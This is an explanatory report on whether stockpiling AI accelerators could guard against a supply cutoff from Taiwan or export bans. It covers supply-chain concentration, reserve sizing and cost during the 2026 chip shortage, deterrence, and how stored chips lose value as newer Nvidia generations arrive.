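# Stockpiling Advanced AI Chips Against a Supply Cutoff: Limits, Obsolescence and Deterrence

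## What counts as a stockpile of AI accelerators, and what could cut off the supply?

An AI accelerator is a chip used for the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence, mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. The best-known examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Companies install thousands of them in data centres to train AI models and run them for users. A few factories make nearly all advanced accelerators, and most of those factories are in Taiwan, which China regards as its own territory. The United States also limits which accelerators Chinese companies may buy. Both countries and their companies therefore have some reason to stockpile chips in case they cannot buy them later.

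Chips are physical objects, so a supplier can withhold them much more easily than data, algorithms or trained models, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. For the same reason, buyers can stockpile chips, and a ban on new sales does not remove the ones they already have.

### From a design to a running data centre

Nvidia designs its Blackwell accelerators, which largely displaced its older H100 in 2025, and other companies manufacture them. Google divides the work further: it sets the architecture of a TPU, and the chip company Broadcom turns that into a physical design and places the factory orders (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*). Few companies design accelerators at scale. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* covers five of them in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia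 accounted for 65.5% of the computing capacity those five shipped, Google for about 22% and China's Huawei for about 3%.

The design goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. Machines there print circuits in layers onto a silicon wafer the size of a dinner plate, which has room for about 60 Blackwell processors. Each processor is called a die before it is cut out and packaged. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines needed to print the finest layers.

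The foundry is almost always TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. It held 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to TrendForce figures in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That market includes cheap, older chips, so TSMC's share of it understates how much advanced production depends on Taiwan. Mickle, in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, puts Taiwan's share of the world's high-end chips at 90%, and considers US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's figure of 97% slightly too high.

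Even 90% may now be slightly too high, because TSMC has started making Blackwell dies in Arizona. The consultant Handel Jones estimates that the Arizona plant handles 30,000 wafers a month, compared with 250,000 to 300,000 on advanced processes at TSMC's plants in Taiwan. He puts Arizona at 10% to 12% of the company's global supply. The estimate appears in UDN's *川普親赴台積電動土典禮！紐時揭為何美企仍難擺脫對台灣依賴*, a Taiwanese summary of New York Times reporting from December 2026.

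Arizona also lags in technology. Manufacturers name each generation of their process, or process node, in nanometres, such as 5 nm, 3 nm or 2 nm, though Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* notes that these labels do not give the physical size of every feature. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area and uses less energy per operation. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC earned 8% of its wafer revenue from 2 nm, 33% from 3 nm and 28% from 5 nm, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026). The Arizona plant can make Blackwell, which uses 4 nm, a refinement of the 5 nm generation. Blackwell's successor, Rubin, uses 3 nm, so for now it is made in Taiwan. UDN reports that TSMC plans to open a 3 nm plant in Arizona by the third quarter of 2027, when production at 1.6 nm should be starting in Taiwan.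 Taiwanese law requires overseas plants to stay at least one generation behind.

A processor die is of little use for AI without fast memory beside it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies mounted close enough to the processor to feed it data as fast as it can work. Three companies make it. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), SK hynix took 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%. Kwon (2026) reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* that the investment bank Bernstein estimated Samsung had overtaken SK hynix by the third quarter. Both companies are South Korean, which matters more to a buyer worried about a cutoff than which of them is ahead.

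Advanced packaging joins the processor dies and the HBM on a shared base so they work as one accelerator. Packaging used to be a cheap last step that protected a chip and wired it to a circuit board. Former Intel chief executive Pat Gelsinger now estimates that it could eventually make up as much as half of a chip product's value, according to NDTV's *As AI Pushes Growth Of Semiconductors, Chip Packaging Gets Competitive*. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, with a technology it calls CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The market researcher DIGITIMES expects 85.8% of the high-end cloud accelerators shipped in 2027 to use TSMC packaging, according to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. Alternatives from Intel and Taiwanese packaging firms account for much of the rest. In July 2026, *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) described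 an American supply chain whose packaging was still done offshore. In December, every die from the Arizona plant still flew to Taiwan for packaging.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares market concentration across the steps using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A single seller scores 10,000, and US antitrust agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. HBM scores 4,174 on 2025 figures (the newer Counterpoint shares would lower it to about 3,900). Advanced packaging scores 8,100, based on a 90% share for TSMC, and EUV lithography scores the full 10,000. The market for cloud computing, where most AI developers rent their accelerators, scores only 1,410.

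Contractors such as Taiwan's Hon Hai and Wistron then build servers around the packaged chips. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's annual report lists both among its manufacturers. This part of the chain is harder to trace, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) finds it spread over Asia, the United States and countries near the data centres, such as Mexico. An accelerator produces nothing until a data centre has racked its server, networked it and connected it to power.

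### Adding up different chips

A count of chips says little when one model does several times the work of another. Analysts therefore convert them to H100-equivalents. The method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from a research group that tracks AI computing, is to take the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divide it by the same figure for an Nvidia H100, and multiply by the number of chips:

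H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. It takes about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to match one H100.

The unit is based on chip specifications, and real performance can differ. It leaves out memory and the links between chips, so two stockpiles of equal size on paper may train a large model at quite different speeds. The chip counts are also uncertain. In most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower, so a difference of 10% or 20% between two national totals means very little.

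### Four things that people call a stockpile

**The installed base** is all the accelerators already in data centres and able to run. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that only 12 to 16 million were operating, depending on whether installation takes two quarters or one. The other 4 to 8 million were still on their way into service. They were not a deliberate reserve, but they would soften the initial effect of a cutoff. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes over 70% of the cumulative total to five American companies and just over 5% to Chinese ones, not counting smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. An installed base needs only electricity, staff and replacement parts to keep computing. Because its owners already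 use it, a government could redirect the work in an emergency but would find little spare capacity.

**An idle reserve** is a store of finished accelerators that the owner keeps out of use against a future cutoff. It needs servers, network equipment, cooling, a building and power before it can do any computing. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the 15 million H100-equivalents then in its database would have drawn over 10 gigawatts, or roughly 0.67 kilowatts each. A data centre draws about twice what its chips do, so at that average a reserve of a million H100-equivalents would need some 1.3 gigawatts, though newer chips would need less. An owner without a data centre would have to build one first, but installing chips in a finished one is fairly quick. In May 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months, and by the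 end of the year it had cut that to weeks.

**A die bank** is a store of processor dies that nobody has yet packaged, and a buyer can store HBM in the same way. Huawei had a use for both, since it relied on dies from TSMC and on imported HBM for its Ascend accelerators until export controls tightened, as You and colleagues report. The two parts are worth little separately. If an accelerator takes *d* dies and *m* stacks of memory, then a store of *D* dies and *M* stacks can yield at most

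min(*D*/*d*, *M*/*m*)

accelerators, before any losses in packaging. Nvidia's B200 takes two dies and eight stacks. A million such dies with two million stacks would make 250,000 accelerators and leave half the dies unused. The holder also needs a packaging plant within reach. An American die bank would at present run into the same problem as the Arizona plant, whose output has to cross the Pacific before it becomes an accelerator.

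**Hoarded chipmaking equipment** is the furthest of the four items from usable computing power. A country that has bought lithography machines ahead of a ban still needs a factory, wafers, chemicals, spare parts, and engineers who can make the process work. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* puts the cost of a cutting-edge plant in the tens of billions of dollars and stresses how hard it is to replicate the expertise behind an economic yield (the share of dies on a wafer that work). Getting from machines to accelerators can take years. But equipment is the only item that can keep producing new chips after outside supply stops, for as long as the owner can maintain it.

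### What could stop the supply

A cutoff can be one-sided, when one rival stops receiving new chips and the other does not, or general, when Taiwanese supply stops for every buyer. A stockpile's value depends heavily on which occurs, because in a one-sided cutoff the rival still receiving chips keeps adding capacity.

| Event | State of the factories | Who loses new chips | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
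| Export ban | Working normally | The country under the ban | One-sided |
| Blockade of Taiwan | Intact, but unable to ship | Every buyer, unless the blockading navy lets some cargo through | Usually general |
| Destruction | Out of action for years | Every buyer | General |
| Seizure | In new hands, perhaps idle | Every buyer if production stops; the captor's rivals if it continues | Either |
| Sabotage | Damage at one site or one step | Depends on the target | Either |

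Export bans are the only item in the table with much of a history in this market. In April 2025 the United States blocked exports of the MI308, an accelerator AMD had designed for Chinese buyers. China has also banned exports to the United States of gallium, a metal used in some chips. It imposed the ban in 2024, and it produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium. Akimitsu uses gallium to explain why such bans work by cutting off supply and hardly at all by raising manufacturers' costs. When an input's price rises by 1%, the product's cost rises by 1% multiplied by the input's share of that cost. If gallium were a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price would add about 0.1% to that cost. But a manufacturer that depends on gallium cannot make the chip at any price without it, so a store of the metal may be worth far more than it cost to buy.

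A blockade and the destruction of factories would affect buyers similarly in the first month but very differently after a year, because intact factories can resume shipping if a blockade ends. Ordinary inventories might cover a short blockade. Mickle describes a confidential 2022 report for the US Semiconductor Industry Association, which found that many of the biggest American technology companies had enough semiconductors to operate for several months. Rebuilding a destroyed plant would take far longer.

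Seizure is the hardest to classify. An occupier that captured TSMC's plants intact would still depend on ASML for machines and parts and on South Korean companies for most HBM, and those suppliers' governments could block the sales. A seizure would therefore probably begin as a general cutoff, though that could change later. Sabotage of one packaging complex in Taiwan could delay accelerators for most of the world, while sabotage of a rival's own plant would mainly hurt that rival. A saboteur could also attack the stockpile itself, and a large reserve in a single warehouse would be an easy target. Even a general cutoff would not affect everyone equally, because Samsung, SMIC and the Arizona plant would still have their own production lines.

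### Two ways a chip supply can deter

Deterrence by punishment means discouraging an act by threatening to retaliate against whoever commits it. Suppose the United States warned China that an attack on Taiwan would end all sales of accelerators to Chinese companies. The attack might still succeed, but China would lose computing power as a result. The "silicon shield", the claim that Taiwan's role in chipmaking protects it from attack, rests partly on similar reasoning.

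Deterrence by denial means discouraging an act by making it unlikely to achieve its aim. If the United States held enough accelerators to keep its AI companies working through a long blockade, Beijing would have less reason to think a blockade could force concessions.

The effect of a stockpile on deterrence therefore depends on who owns it. A Chinese stockpile would soften the punishment in the first case, and an American one would provide the denial in the second. Both effects require the other government to know about the stockpile and believe that it works, so a secret reserve could help a country through a cutoff but would not discourage anyone from starting one.

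## How large a reserve could be built while the chip factories are full?

Anyone building a reserve of idle accelerators has to outbid companies that would use the chips immediately. In 2024 and 2025, those companies were mostly short of electric power. In 2026 they ran short of chips, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, a May 2026 study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Rental prices for older accelerators rose, and Anthropic tightened its limits on customers' use of its models during busy hours.

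### Why production rises slowly

Manufacturers make processors and memory in clean rooms, which take years to build. A new plant for advanced processors takes two to four years, sometimes longer. Even a plant with free machines would need months to fill an order. Epoch AI estimates that the foundry makes the dies about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before shipment. A buyer who ordered on 1 January would receive nothing until late April, even if TSMC started the same day.

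Chipmakers could have begun building earlier. CNAS found that TSMC and the large memory companies invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, although ChatGPT had set off the AI boom by then. They had recently lost money by overbuilding. Early in the pandemic, carmakers and electronics companies cancelled chip orders, and when demand recovered, other buyers had taken the manufacturing capacity. The shortage cost the car industry an estimated $210 billion in 2021. Buyers then ordered the same chips twice to be sure of getting them, and chipmakers expanded to meet orders that exceeded real demand. Memory companies have been through this cycle repeatedly, and the number of significant producers has fallen from more than 20 in the 1990s to three main ones today.

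TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has said he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real. The company reserves capacity for steady customers such as Apple, even at lower prices. Wei has reason to distrust a stockpile order, because it is large, arrives all at once and ends when the reserve is full. A government could promise to keep buying for years, but a factory started in response in late 2026 would open between late 2028 and 2030.

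### What was scarce in 2026

In early 2025 TSMC was using about 70% of its 3 nm capacity. By the end of that year it was using close to 100%, and at times more than 100% because it ran its machines past their planned output, partly by delaying maintenance. CNAS considers 3 nm the tightest of TSMC's processes because Nvidia's Rubin and Google's TPUv7 both use it. Customers had booked the 2 nm lines through 2028, and had reserved the whole output of a fourth Arizona plant before its construction began. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity.

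Output from the 3 nm lines grew during the year. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because the newer models are also more powerful. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter, Epoch AI notes, but had started shipping the chip by October. The 2 nm process is also well into production, but its lines are fully booked, so a new customer would have to persuade an existing one to give up its place.

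Memory production may be harder to expand than processor production. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many memory wafers as a gigabyte of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers, and each generation of accelerator uses more HBM. Some DRAM prices rose by over 600% in 2025, and analysts expected the shortage to shrink the phone market by 13% and the PC market by 11% in 2026. Memory makers cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money, and SK hynix's chief executive has said the shortage could last until 2030. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes HBM as perhaps the tightest limit on accelerator production in late 2025, and its November 2026 update still describes demand as exceeding supply.

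Advanced packaging has improved most. It held back the whole industry in 2023, when TSMC could package about 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month with its CoWoS technology. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC could package 65,000 to 75,000 a month by the end of 2025. The industry analysts at SemiAnalysis, quoted by CNAS, described packaging in early 2026 as tight but easing. It could still hold up individual buyers. Analysts reportedly cut their forecast of Google's 2026 TPU production from four million chips to three million because of a lack of packaging. Shipments of 800,000 in the third quarter, an annual rate of 3.2 million, fit the lower forecast better.

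Wei told investors in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027. CNAS expected chips to stay scarce at least through the end of 2026, and they did. In September, Broadcom's chief financial officer described a partnership with two investment firms to provide more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. A reserve buyer who waited for the shortage to ease in 2027 would compete with orders on that scale.

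### An older chip competing with a newer one

Nvidia's attempt to sell the H200 in China suggests that a government would do little to avoid this competition by storing older models, even though AI companies want them less. The H200 is an H100 with more memory, and President Trump approved its export to China in December 2025. In *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025), TechInsights estimated Chinese demand at $40 billion to $50 billion if supply were unlimited, and warned that the orders would compete directly with those of existing customers. That much money would buy 1.6 to 2 million H200s at $25,000 each, about what Nvidia has earned per chip from that generation.

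Few of those sales had gone through by March 2026. Beijing had restricted Chinese companies' purchases of the chip to help domestic chipmakers, according to Semafor's *Nvidia stops making China-bound AI chips* (2026), and Nvidia held US licences for only small amounts. Nvidia then stopped making H200s for China and moved the capacity at TSMC to Rubin, for which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had already placed firm orders. The Standard's *Nvidia halts China bound H200 output shifts TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin* carries the Financial Times report of the change, which cites two people with knowledge of it.

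On 17 March Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company now had licences for many Chinese customers and was restarting H200 production, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026). Nvidia had changed its plans twice in a few weeks, depending on which orders it could count on.

H200 dies are made on a process in the 5 nm family and Rubin dies on a 3 nm process, but both chips need packaging and HBM, and TSMC can use wafers for Blackwell instead of H200s. CNAS concludes that every H200 sold to China reduces the supply available to American buyers. US rules require exporters to certify that their sales do not divert capacity from the American market, and CNAS doubts that any company could credibly certify this.

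The same reasoning applies to H200s stockpiled in an American warehouse. The H200 also gets less computing power from each die. It has one processor die and counts as one H100-equivalent, while a B200 has two and counts as about 2.5, so each B200 die provides about a quarter more computing power. Storing older chips would make sense mainly if they already exist and their owners are ready to sell them.

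### What one quarter's output amounts to

Suppose a government bought everything the industry made in three months and locked it away. If total computing capacity multiplies by *g* each year and nobody retires any chips, the total three months ago was *g*^(−1/4) times today's. The last quarter's output therefore makes up this share of all capacity:

share = 1 − *g*^(−1/4)

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. At that rate the formula gives 26% of the total. However, the estimate includes the surge of 2023, when quarterly additions were growing about sixfold a year. Since 2024 they have grown about 2.5-fold a year, by Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate. Epoch AI also found some signs of a further slowdown, but these were not statistically significant and may only reflect the gap between Blackwell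 and Rubin. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year for which Epoch AI has figures. Growth of 2.5- to 2.6-fold a year gives 20% or 21%, so a fifth is now a better estimate than a quarter.

By Epoch AI's figures, the last quarter of 2025 accounted for about 4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of that year, which is also a fifth.

Locking away that much would reduce usable capacity to its level three months earlier. The setback would shrink over time, because the reserve would stay the same size while new chips added to the total stock.

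The table gives the size and price of a one-quarter reserve at three dates. The 2025 figures come from Epoch AI's sales estimates, and the figures for the end of 2026 are extrapolated from recent growth.

| | Third quarter 2025 | Fourth quarter 2025 | Fourth quarter 2026 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accelerators sold to date, in H100-equivalents | 16 million | 20 million | 52 million |
| One quarter's output, in H100-equivalents | 3.7 million | 4 million | 10 to 11 million |
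| Number of chips | 2.4 million | about 2.7 million | 4 to 5 million |
| Price of the chips | $51 billion | $60 billion | about $115 billion |

Adding up the models in the January dataset gives 2.7 million chips for the third quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a later cut in the estimate for Amazon's Trainium2, from a total of about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million. Spreading that cut evenly removes about 250,000 chips from the quarter. The $60 billion for the fourth quarter is the sum of Epoch AI's spending estimates for each type of chip. The figure of $115 billion a year later is that sum multiplied by 2.5 for the growth in capacity and divided by 1.3, because a dollar buys about 30% more computing each year. The projected number of chips assumes that the average chip has the computing power of 2 to 2.5 H100s. The TPUs Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 averaged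 2.5.

On the same basis, the industry's annual output was about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and should come to about 32 million in 2026.

A government would pay more than the prices in the table, which leave out servers, networking and buildings. Epoch AI's *Methodology* cites one estimate that a server with eight H100s sold for about 38% more than the eight chips alone. The table also prices TPUs at what Google pays Broadcom, about $4,000 for the TPU v6e that made up most TPU shipments in 2025. No outside buyer could count on that price. Replacing the TPUs with Nvidia B300s of equal computing power would have added about $10 billion to the cost in the third quarter of 2025. A purchase this large would also raise prices, because long contracts already cover much of the supply.

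Epoch AI estimates from customs records that about 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has gone to the United States. A reserve equal to one quarter of American purchases in late 2026 would hold 7 to 8 million H100-equivalents and cost about $83 billion, not counting servers. It would leave about a fifth of American capacity idle.

### Where spare chips might come from

A reserve would hurt AI companies less if it were built from chips they could not switch on yet, or from chips made with factory capacity that now serves other industries.

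Chips waiting for power or buildings look like the largest pool a reserve could draw on. At the end of 2025, 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents had been sold but were not yet running, equal to one or two quarters' output. Much of this stock was still going through normal delivery and installation. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia may record a sale when a chip goes to a server maker, before any data centre has received it. If delivery and installation normally take six weeks, about 2 million H100-equivalents would be at that stage at any time, leaving 2 to 6 million delayed for other reasons.

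The real number could be much lower, because these figures depend on assumed installation times. CNAS also points out that a company expecting to run short of power orders fewer accelerators, so few chips may be stranded. A government could borrow the stranded chips, but their owners would want them back once they had electricity, so the reserve would last only as long as new data centres kept falling behind schedule.

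**Factory capacity that now serves phones** could supply plenty of processor dies, but very little of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or CoWoS packaging that AI chips also need. In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging but only about 12% of its 3 nm to 5 nm wafers, according to Epoch AI. Phones and other products took most of the remaining wafers. The world produced 3.2 to 3.5 million of these wafers a year, so 1% is about 33,000. At 60 dies per wafer and two dies per B200, that would be enough for about a million B200s before losses, or 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

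AI companies have expanded for years by outbidding phone makers for these wafers. They had less room to do so in 2026, at least on the crowded 3 nm lines. If their wafer use had grown as fast as their computing capacity, their share would have risen from 12% to about 30%, though newer chips provide more computing capacity per wafer and total production also grew.

The extra dies would fill a die bank, which could be fairly cheap. Epoch AI estimates that logic dies make up only 13% to 14% of an accelerator's component cost, while memory's share rose from 52% to 63% over 2024 and 2025. Component spending came to $52 billion in 2025, so the dies for an average quarter cost about $1.8 billion to make, though chip designers would charge far more for them. The matching HBM cost about $8 billion, and nobody could buy it in quantity.

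A government that bought all the HBM and packaging capacity left over by the four large chip designers in 2025 could have added at most a ninth to their output, or about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Diverting ordinary memory production from phones would yield more, but would hurt phone buyers considerably. An H200 carries 141 gigabytes of HBM, which uses up wafers that could have made 420 to 560 gigabytes of DRAM, enough for 35 to 47 phones with 12 gigabytes each. A million H200s would take the memory of some 40 million phones, and the memory makers would still have to convert their production lines.

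**Chips meant for export** would add less to a reserve than the debate over sales to China might suggest. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. At that share, stopping every foreign sale to China would free at most a million H100-equivalents in a quarter like the last one of 2026. The $40 billion to $50 billion in possible H200 orders would have meant 1.6 to 2 million in total, but they would still have had to be made. When the Chinese orders became doubtful, Nvidia moved the production capacity to Rubin within days or weeks, so a reserve buyer would have had to place a firm order quickly.

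Countries other than the United States and China have received the remaining 18%, which would be about 2 million H100-equivalents in the same quarter. According to CNAS, most of these exports go to data centres that American companies are building abroad, so keeping the chips at home would take them from the same companies. It might also leave those companies short of powered buildings again, since they have planned some of their expansion around foreign sites. Chips without a building would be easy to store, but their owners would lose the computing they had planned to sell.

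**A small share of regular output**, set aside over a longer period, would disrupt the market less than a single large purchase. If a buyer takes a fraction *f* of all new chips for *t* years, the reserve's share of total capacity at the end is

reserve share = *f* × (1 − *g*^(−*t*))

If total capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, a buyer who takes 10% of output will hold 6% of total capacity after one year and 8.4% after two. That share can never exceed 10%. In 2026 a tenth of world output would have been about 3.2 million H100-equivalents and cost roughly $35 billion for the chips alone. To store a fifth of all capacity after one year of steady buying, the buyer would have to take a third of the industry's output.

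## Why does a stored accelerator lose value when newer chips appear?

A reserve filled over two years holds chips of different ages. The oldest still work as well as they did when new, but the newest do the same work with less electricity and for less money. Kshirsagar argues in *Lifespan of AI Chips* that a cloud company's three-year-old chips can become economically obsolete while they still work, once competitors run much better ones. Stored chips can become obsolete in the same way, even if they have never been used.

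A stockpile loses value partly because newer chips are better and partly because companies buy many more chips each year, which makes a fixed stock a smaller share of the world's computing capacity. This second effect, dilution, would happen even if chip designs stopped improving.

### Nvidia's accelerators from 2020 to 2028

An accelerator can process more numbers per second when it stores each one in fewer bits, but the numbers are then less precise. Nvidia therefore publishes a separate speed for each number format, usually in petaflops (units of 10¹⁵ operations per second). It also publishes higher "sparse" speeds, which assume that the chip can skip many numbers because they are zero. Programmers mostly ignored this feature in earlier generations because forcing half the values to zero made models less accurate, according to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026). The table uses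 the lower "dense" speeds.

The figures for Hopper (the H100's generation) and Blackwell come mainly from Nvidia's technical description of Blackwell Ultra, and the Rubin figures come from Nvidia's current Rubin product page. The A100's speeds come from slides hosted by ACM, a computing society, and its process node comes from Wccftech's *NVIDIA Feynman GPU Gets 3D Die-Stacking, Custom HBM, & Next-Gen Rosa CPU*.

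| Accelerator | Launch | Process node | 16-bit petaflops | 8-bit petaflops | 4-bit petaflops | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 0.31 | 0.62 (whole numbers only) | 1.2 (whole numbers only) | 80 GB | 2 TB/s | 400 W |
| H100 (Hopper) | 2022 | 4N (5 nm family) | 0.99 | 2 | none | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 700 W |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | 4NP (5 nm family) | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,200 W |
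| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2025 | 4NP (5 nm family) | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,400 W |
| Rubin | 2026 | 3 nm | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 2,300 W |
| Feynman | 2028 (planned) | A16 (1.6 nm) | – | – | – | custom HBM | – | – |

The B200 row describes the fastest version. A version for ordinary eight-chip servers runs at 1,000 W and is about a tenth slower.

Some of these numbers may still change. In January 2026 Nvidia gave Rubin's memory bandwidth as 22 TB/s. Chu and colleagues expected early units to be closer to 20 TB/s because memory makers were struggling to reach the higher speed, and Nvidia has since lowered the figure to 19.2 TB/s. An intermediate chip, Rubin Ultra, should arrive in 2027. Nvidia wanted it to have up to 1 TB of memory, but Wccftech reports that manufacturing problems have forced a smaller design. Nvidia has announced that Feynman will use stacked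 processor dies, custom memory and TSMC's A16 process, according to Jon Peddie Research.

### How much of the gain comes from a new process node?

TSMC makes two generations of Nvidia accelerator, Hopper and Blackwell, on the same family of process nodes. Hopper uses 4N, a version of TSMC's 5 nm process customised for Nvidia, and data-centre Blackwell chips use 4NP, a further tuning of 4N (HWCooling, *Blackwell*). Analysts had expected Nvidia to move to 3 nm for Blackwell, and Moyer's *Blackwell Sets New AI Performance Bar* calls the choice of 4 nm a surprise.

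The B200 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100 at 8-bit computation, mostly because its packaging joins two dies into what software treats as one chip. Each die is about as large as a lithography machine can print, and is only 25% faster than the H100's die, with 30% more transistors. The B300 then increased both memory and 4-bit speed by 50% on the same process. A chip can therefore fall well behind without any change of node, so freezing the world's chipmaking at 5 nm would not stop a country's stockpile from losing value.

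Rubin did move to a new node. Chu and colleagues break down its 3.5-fold gain in 8-bit and 4-bit speed over Blackwell into three factors:

1.4 (more processing units) × 2 (wider arithmetic circuits) × 1.25 (a faster clock) = 3.5

Nvidia widened the circuits only for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, so 16-bit speed rose by a factor of just 1.6. If all the extra processing units and the faster clock are attributed to the 3 nm process, it accounts for a factor of 1.75 and the wider circuits for the other factor of 2. This split is rough because the wider circuits also needed room, which the 3 nm process provided by fitting in 60% more transistors, and because some of the faster clock may come from the much higher power limit.

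Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, gives the node an even smaller role over a longer period. In Dally (2024), *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, the peak speed of a single Nvidia chip rises about 5,000-fold between 2012 and 2024:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter number formats, from 32 bits down to 4 | 32 |
| Instructions that do more work at once | 12.5 |
| Process node, from 28 nm to 4 nm | 3 |
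| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2 |
| Larger total die area | 2 |
| All five multiplied | 4,800 |

The 5,000-fold figure overstates the practical gain because it includes the sparsity feature, which programmers mostly ignored. Dally's split also understates the node's contribution. Newer nodes fit far more transistors into the same area, and designers used many of them for the circuits that execute the larger instructions. TSMC says its 7 nm process alone has three times the logic density of its 16 nm process. But even if the node's factor were 10 instead of 3, design and number formats would explain most of the increase.

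TSMC's figures for its next nodes give a rough forecast for Feynman. Its improved 2 nm process, N2P, uses 36% less power than an early version of 3 nm at the same speed, and A16 should use another 15% to 20% less. Together they would cut energy per operation by about 46% to 49%. A buyer who stores Rubin chips now should therefore expect newer chips to do almost twice as much computing per watt by 2028 from the process change alone.

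### Energy per operation and the limits of a building

Dividing a chip's maximum power by its 8-bit speed gives the energy per operation, which is about 0.64 trillionths of a joule on an A100, 0.35 on an H100, 0.24 on a B200 and 0.13 on Rubin. Part of this saving comes from the larger instructions in Dally's list. In Dally's example, fetching an instruction and its data uses about 30 trillionths of a joule, however much arithmetic the instruction does. That overhead is about 20 times the energy of the arithmetic for a simple multiplication and addition, but only about a fifth of it for an instruction that multiplies small matrices.

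Electricity is a small part of an accelerator's cost. An H100 draws 1.37 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 11 cents an hour. A building's power supply is a tighter constraint, because every old chip there uses power that a newer chip could use.

Nvidia says that a 100-megawatt data centre would fit 40,000 Rubin chips, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip. SemiAnalysis estimates 1.71 kilowatts for the server version of the B200 and 2.12 for the B300. All three figures include the power used by everything around the chip. The data centre's computing capacity, given here in exaflops (thousands of petaflops), is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each one.

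| Chips in the building | Number of chips | 8-bit exaflops | Compared with Rubin | 16-bit exaflops | Compared with Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 40,000 | 700 | 100% | 160 | 100% |
| B300 | 47,200 | 236 | 34% | 118 | 74% |
| B200 | 58,500 | 263 | 38% | 132 | 82% |
| H100 | 73,000 | 144 | 21% | 72 | 45% |

A building filled with Blackwell chips, which are one generation old, would have about 62% to 66% less 8-bit computing power than one filled with current-generation chips. With Hopper chips, which are two generations old, it would have 79% less. The losses are much smaller for 16-bit work, at 18% to 26% for Blackwell and 55% for Hopper.

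Nvidia's figure of 40,000 Rubin chips is probably optimistic. It allows 2.5 kilowatts per chip, and a Rubin running at its maximum of 2.3 would leave only 0.2 for cooling, processors and network equipment. The chips therefore presumably run below maximum power, and perhaps below full speed. In SemiAnalysis' figures for the three older chips, this other equipment takes about 0.7 kilowatts per chip. If Rubin needs the same and runs at full power, the building holds about 33,000 chips. The loss in 8-bit computing then falls to 55–60% for Blackwell and 75% for Hopper, and the B200 matches Rubin in 16-bit work.

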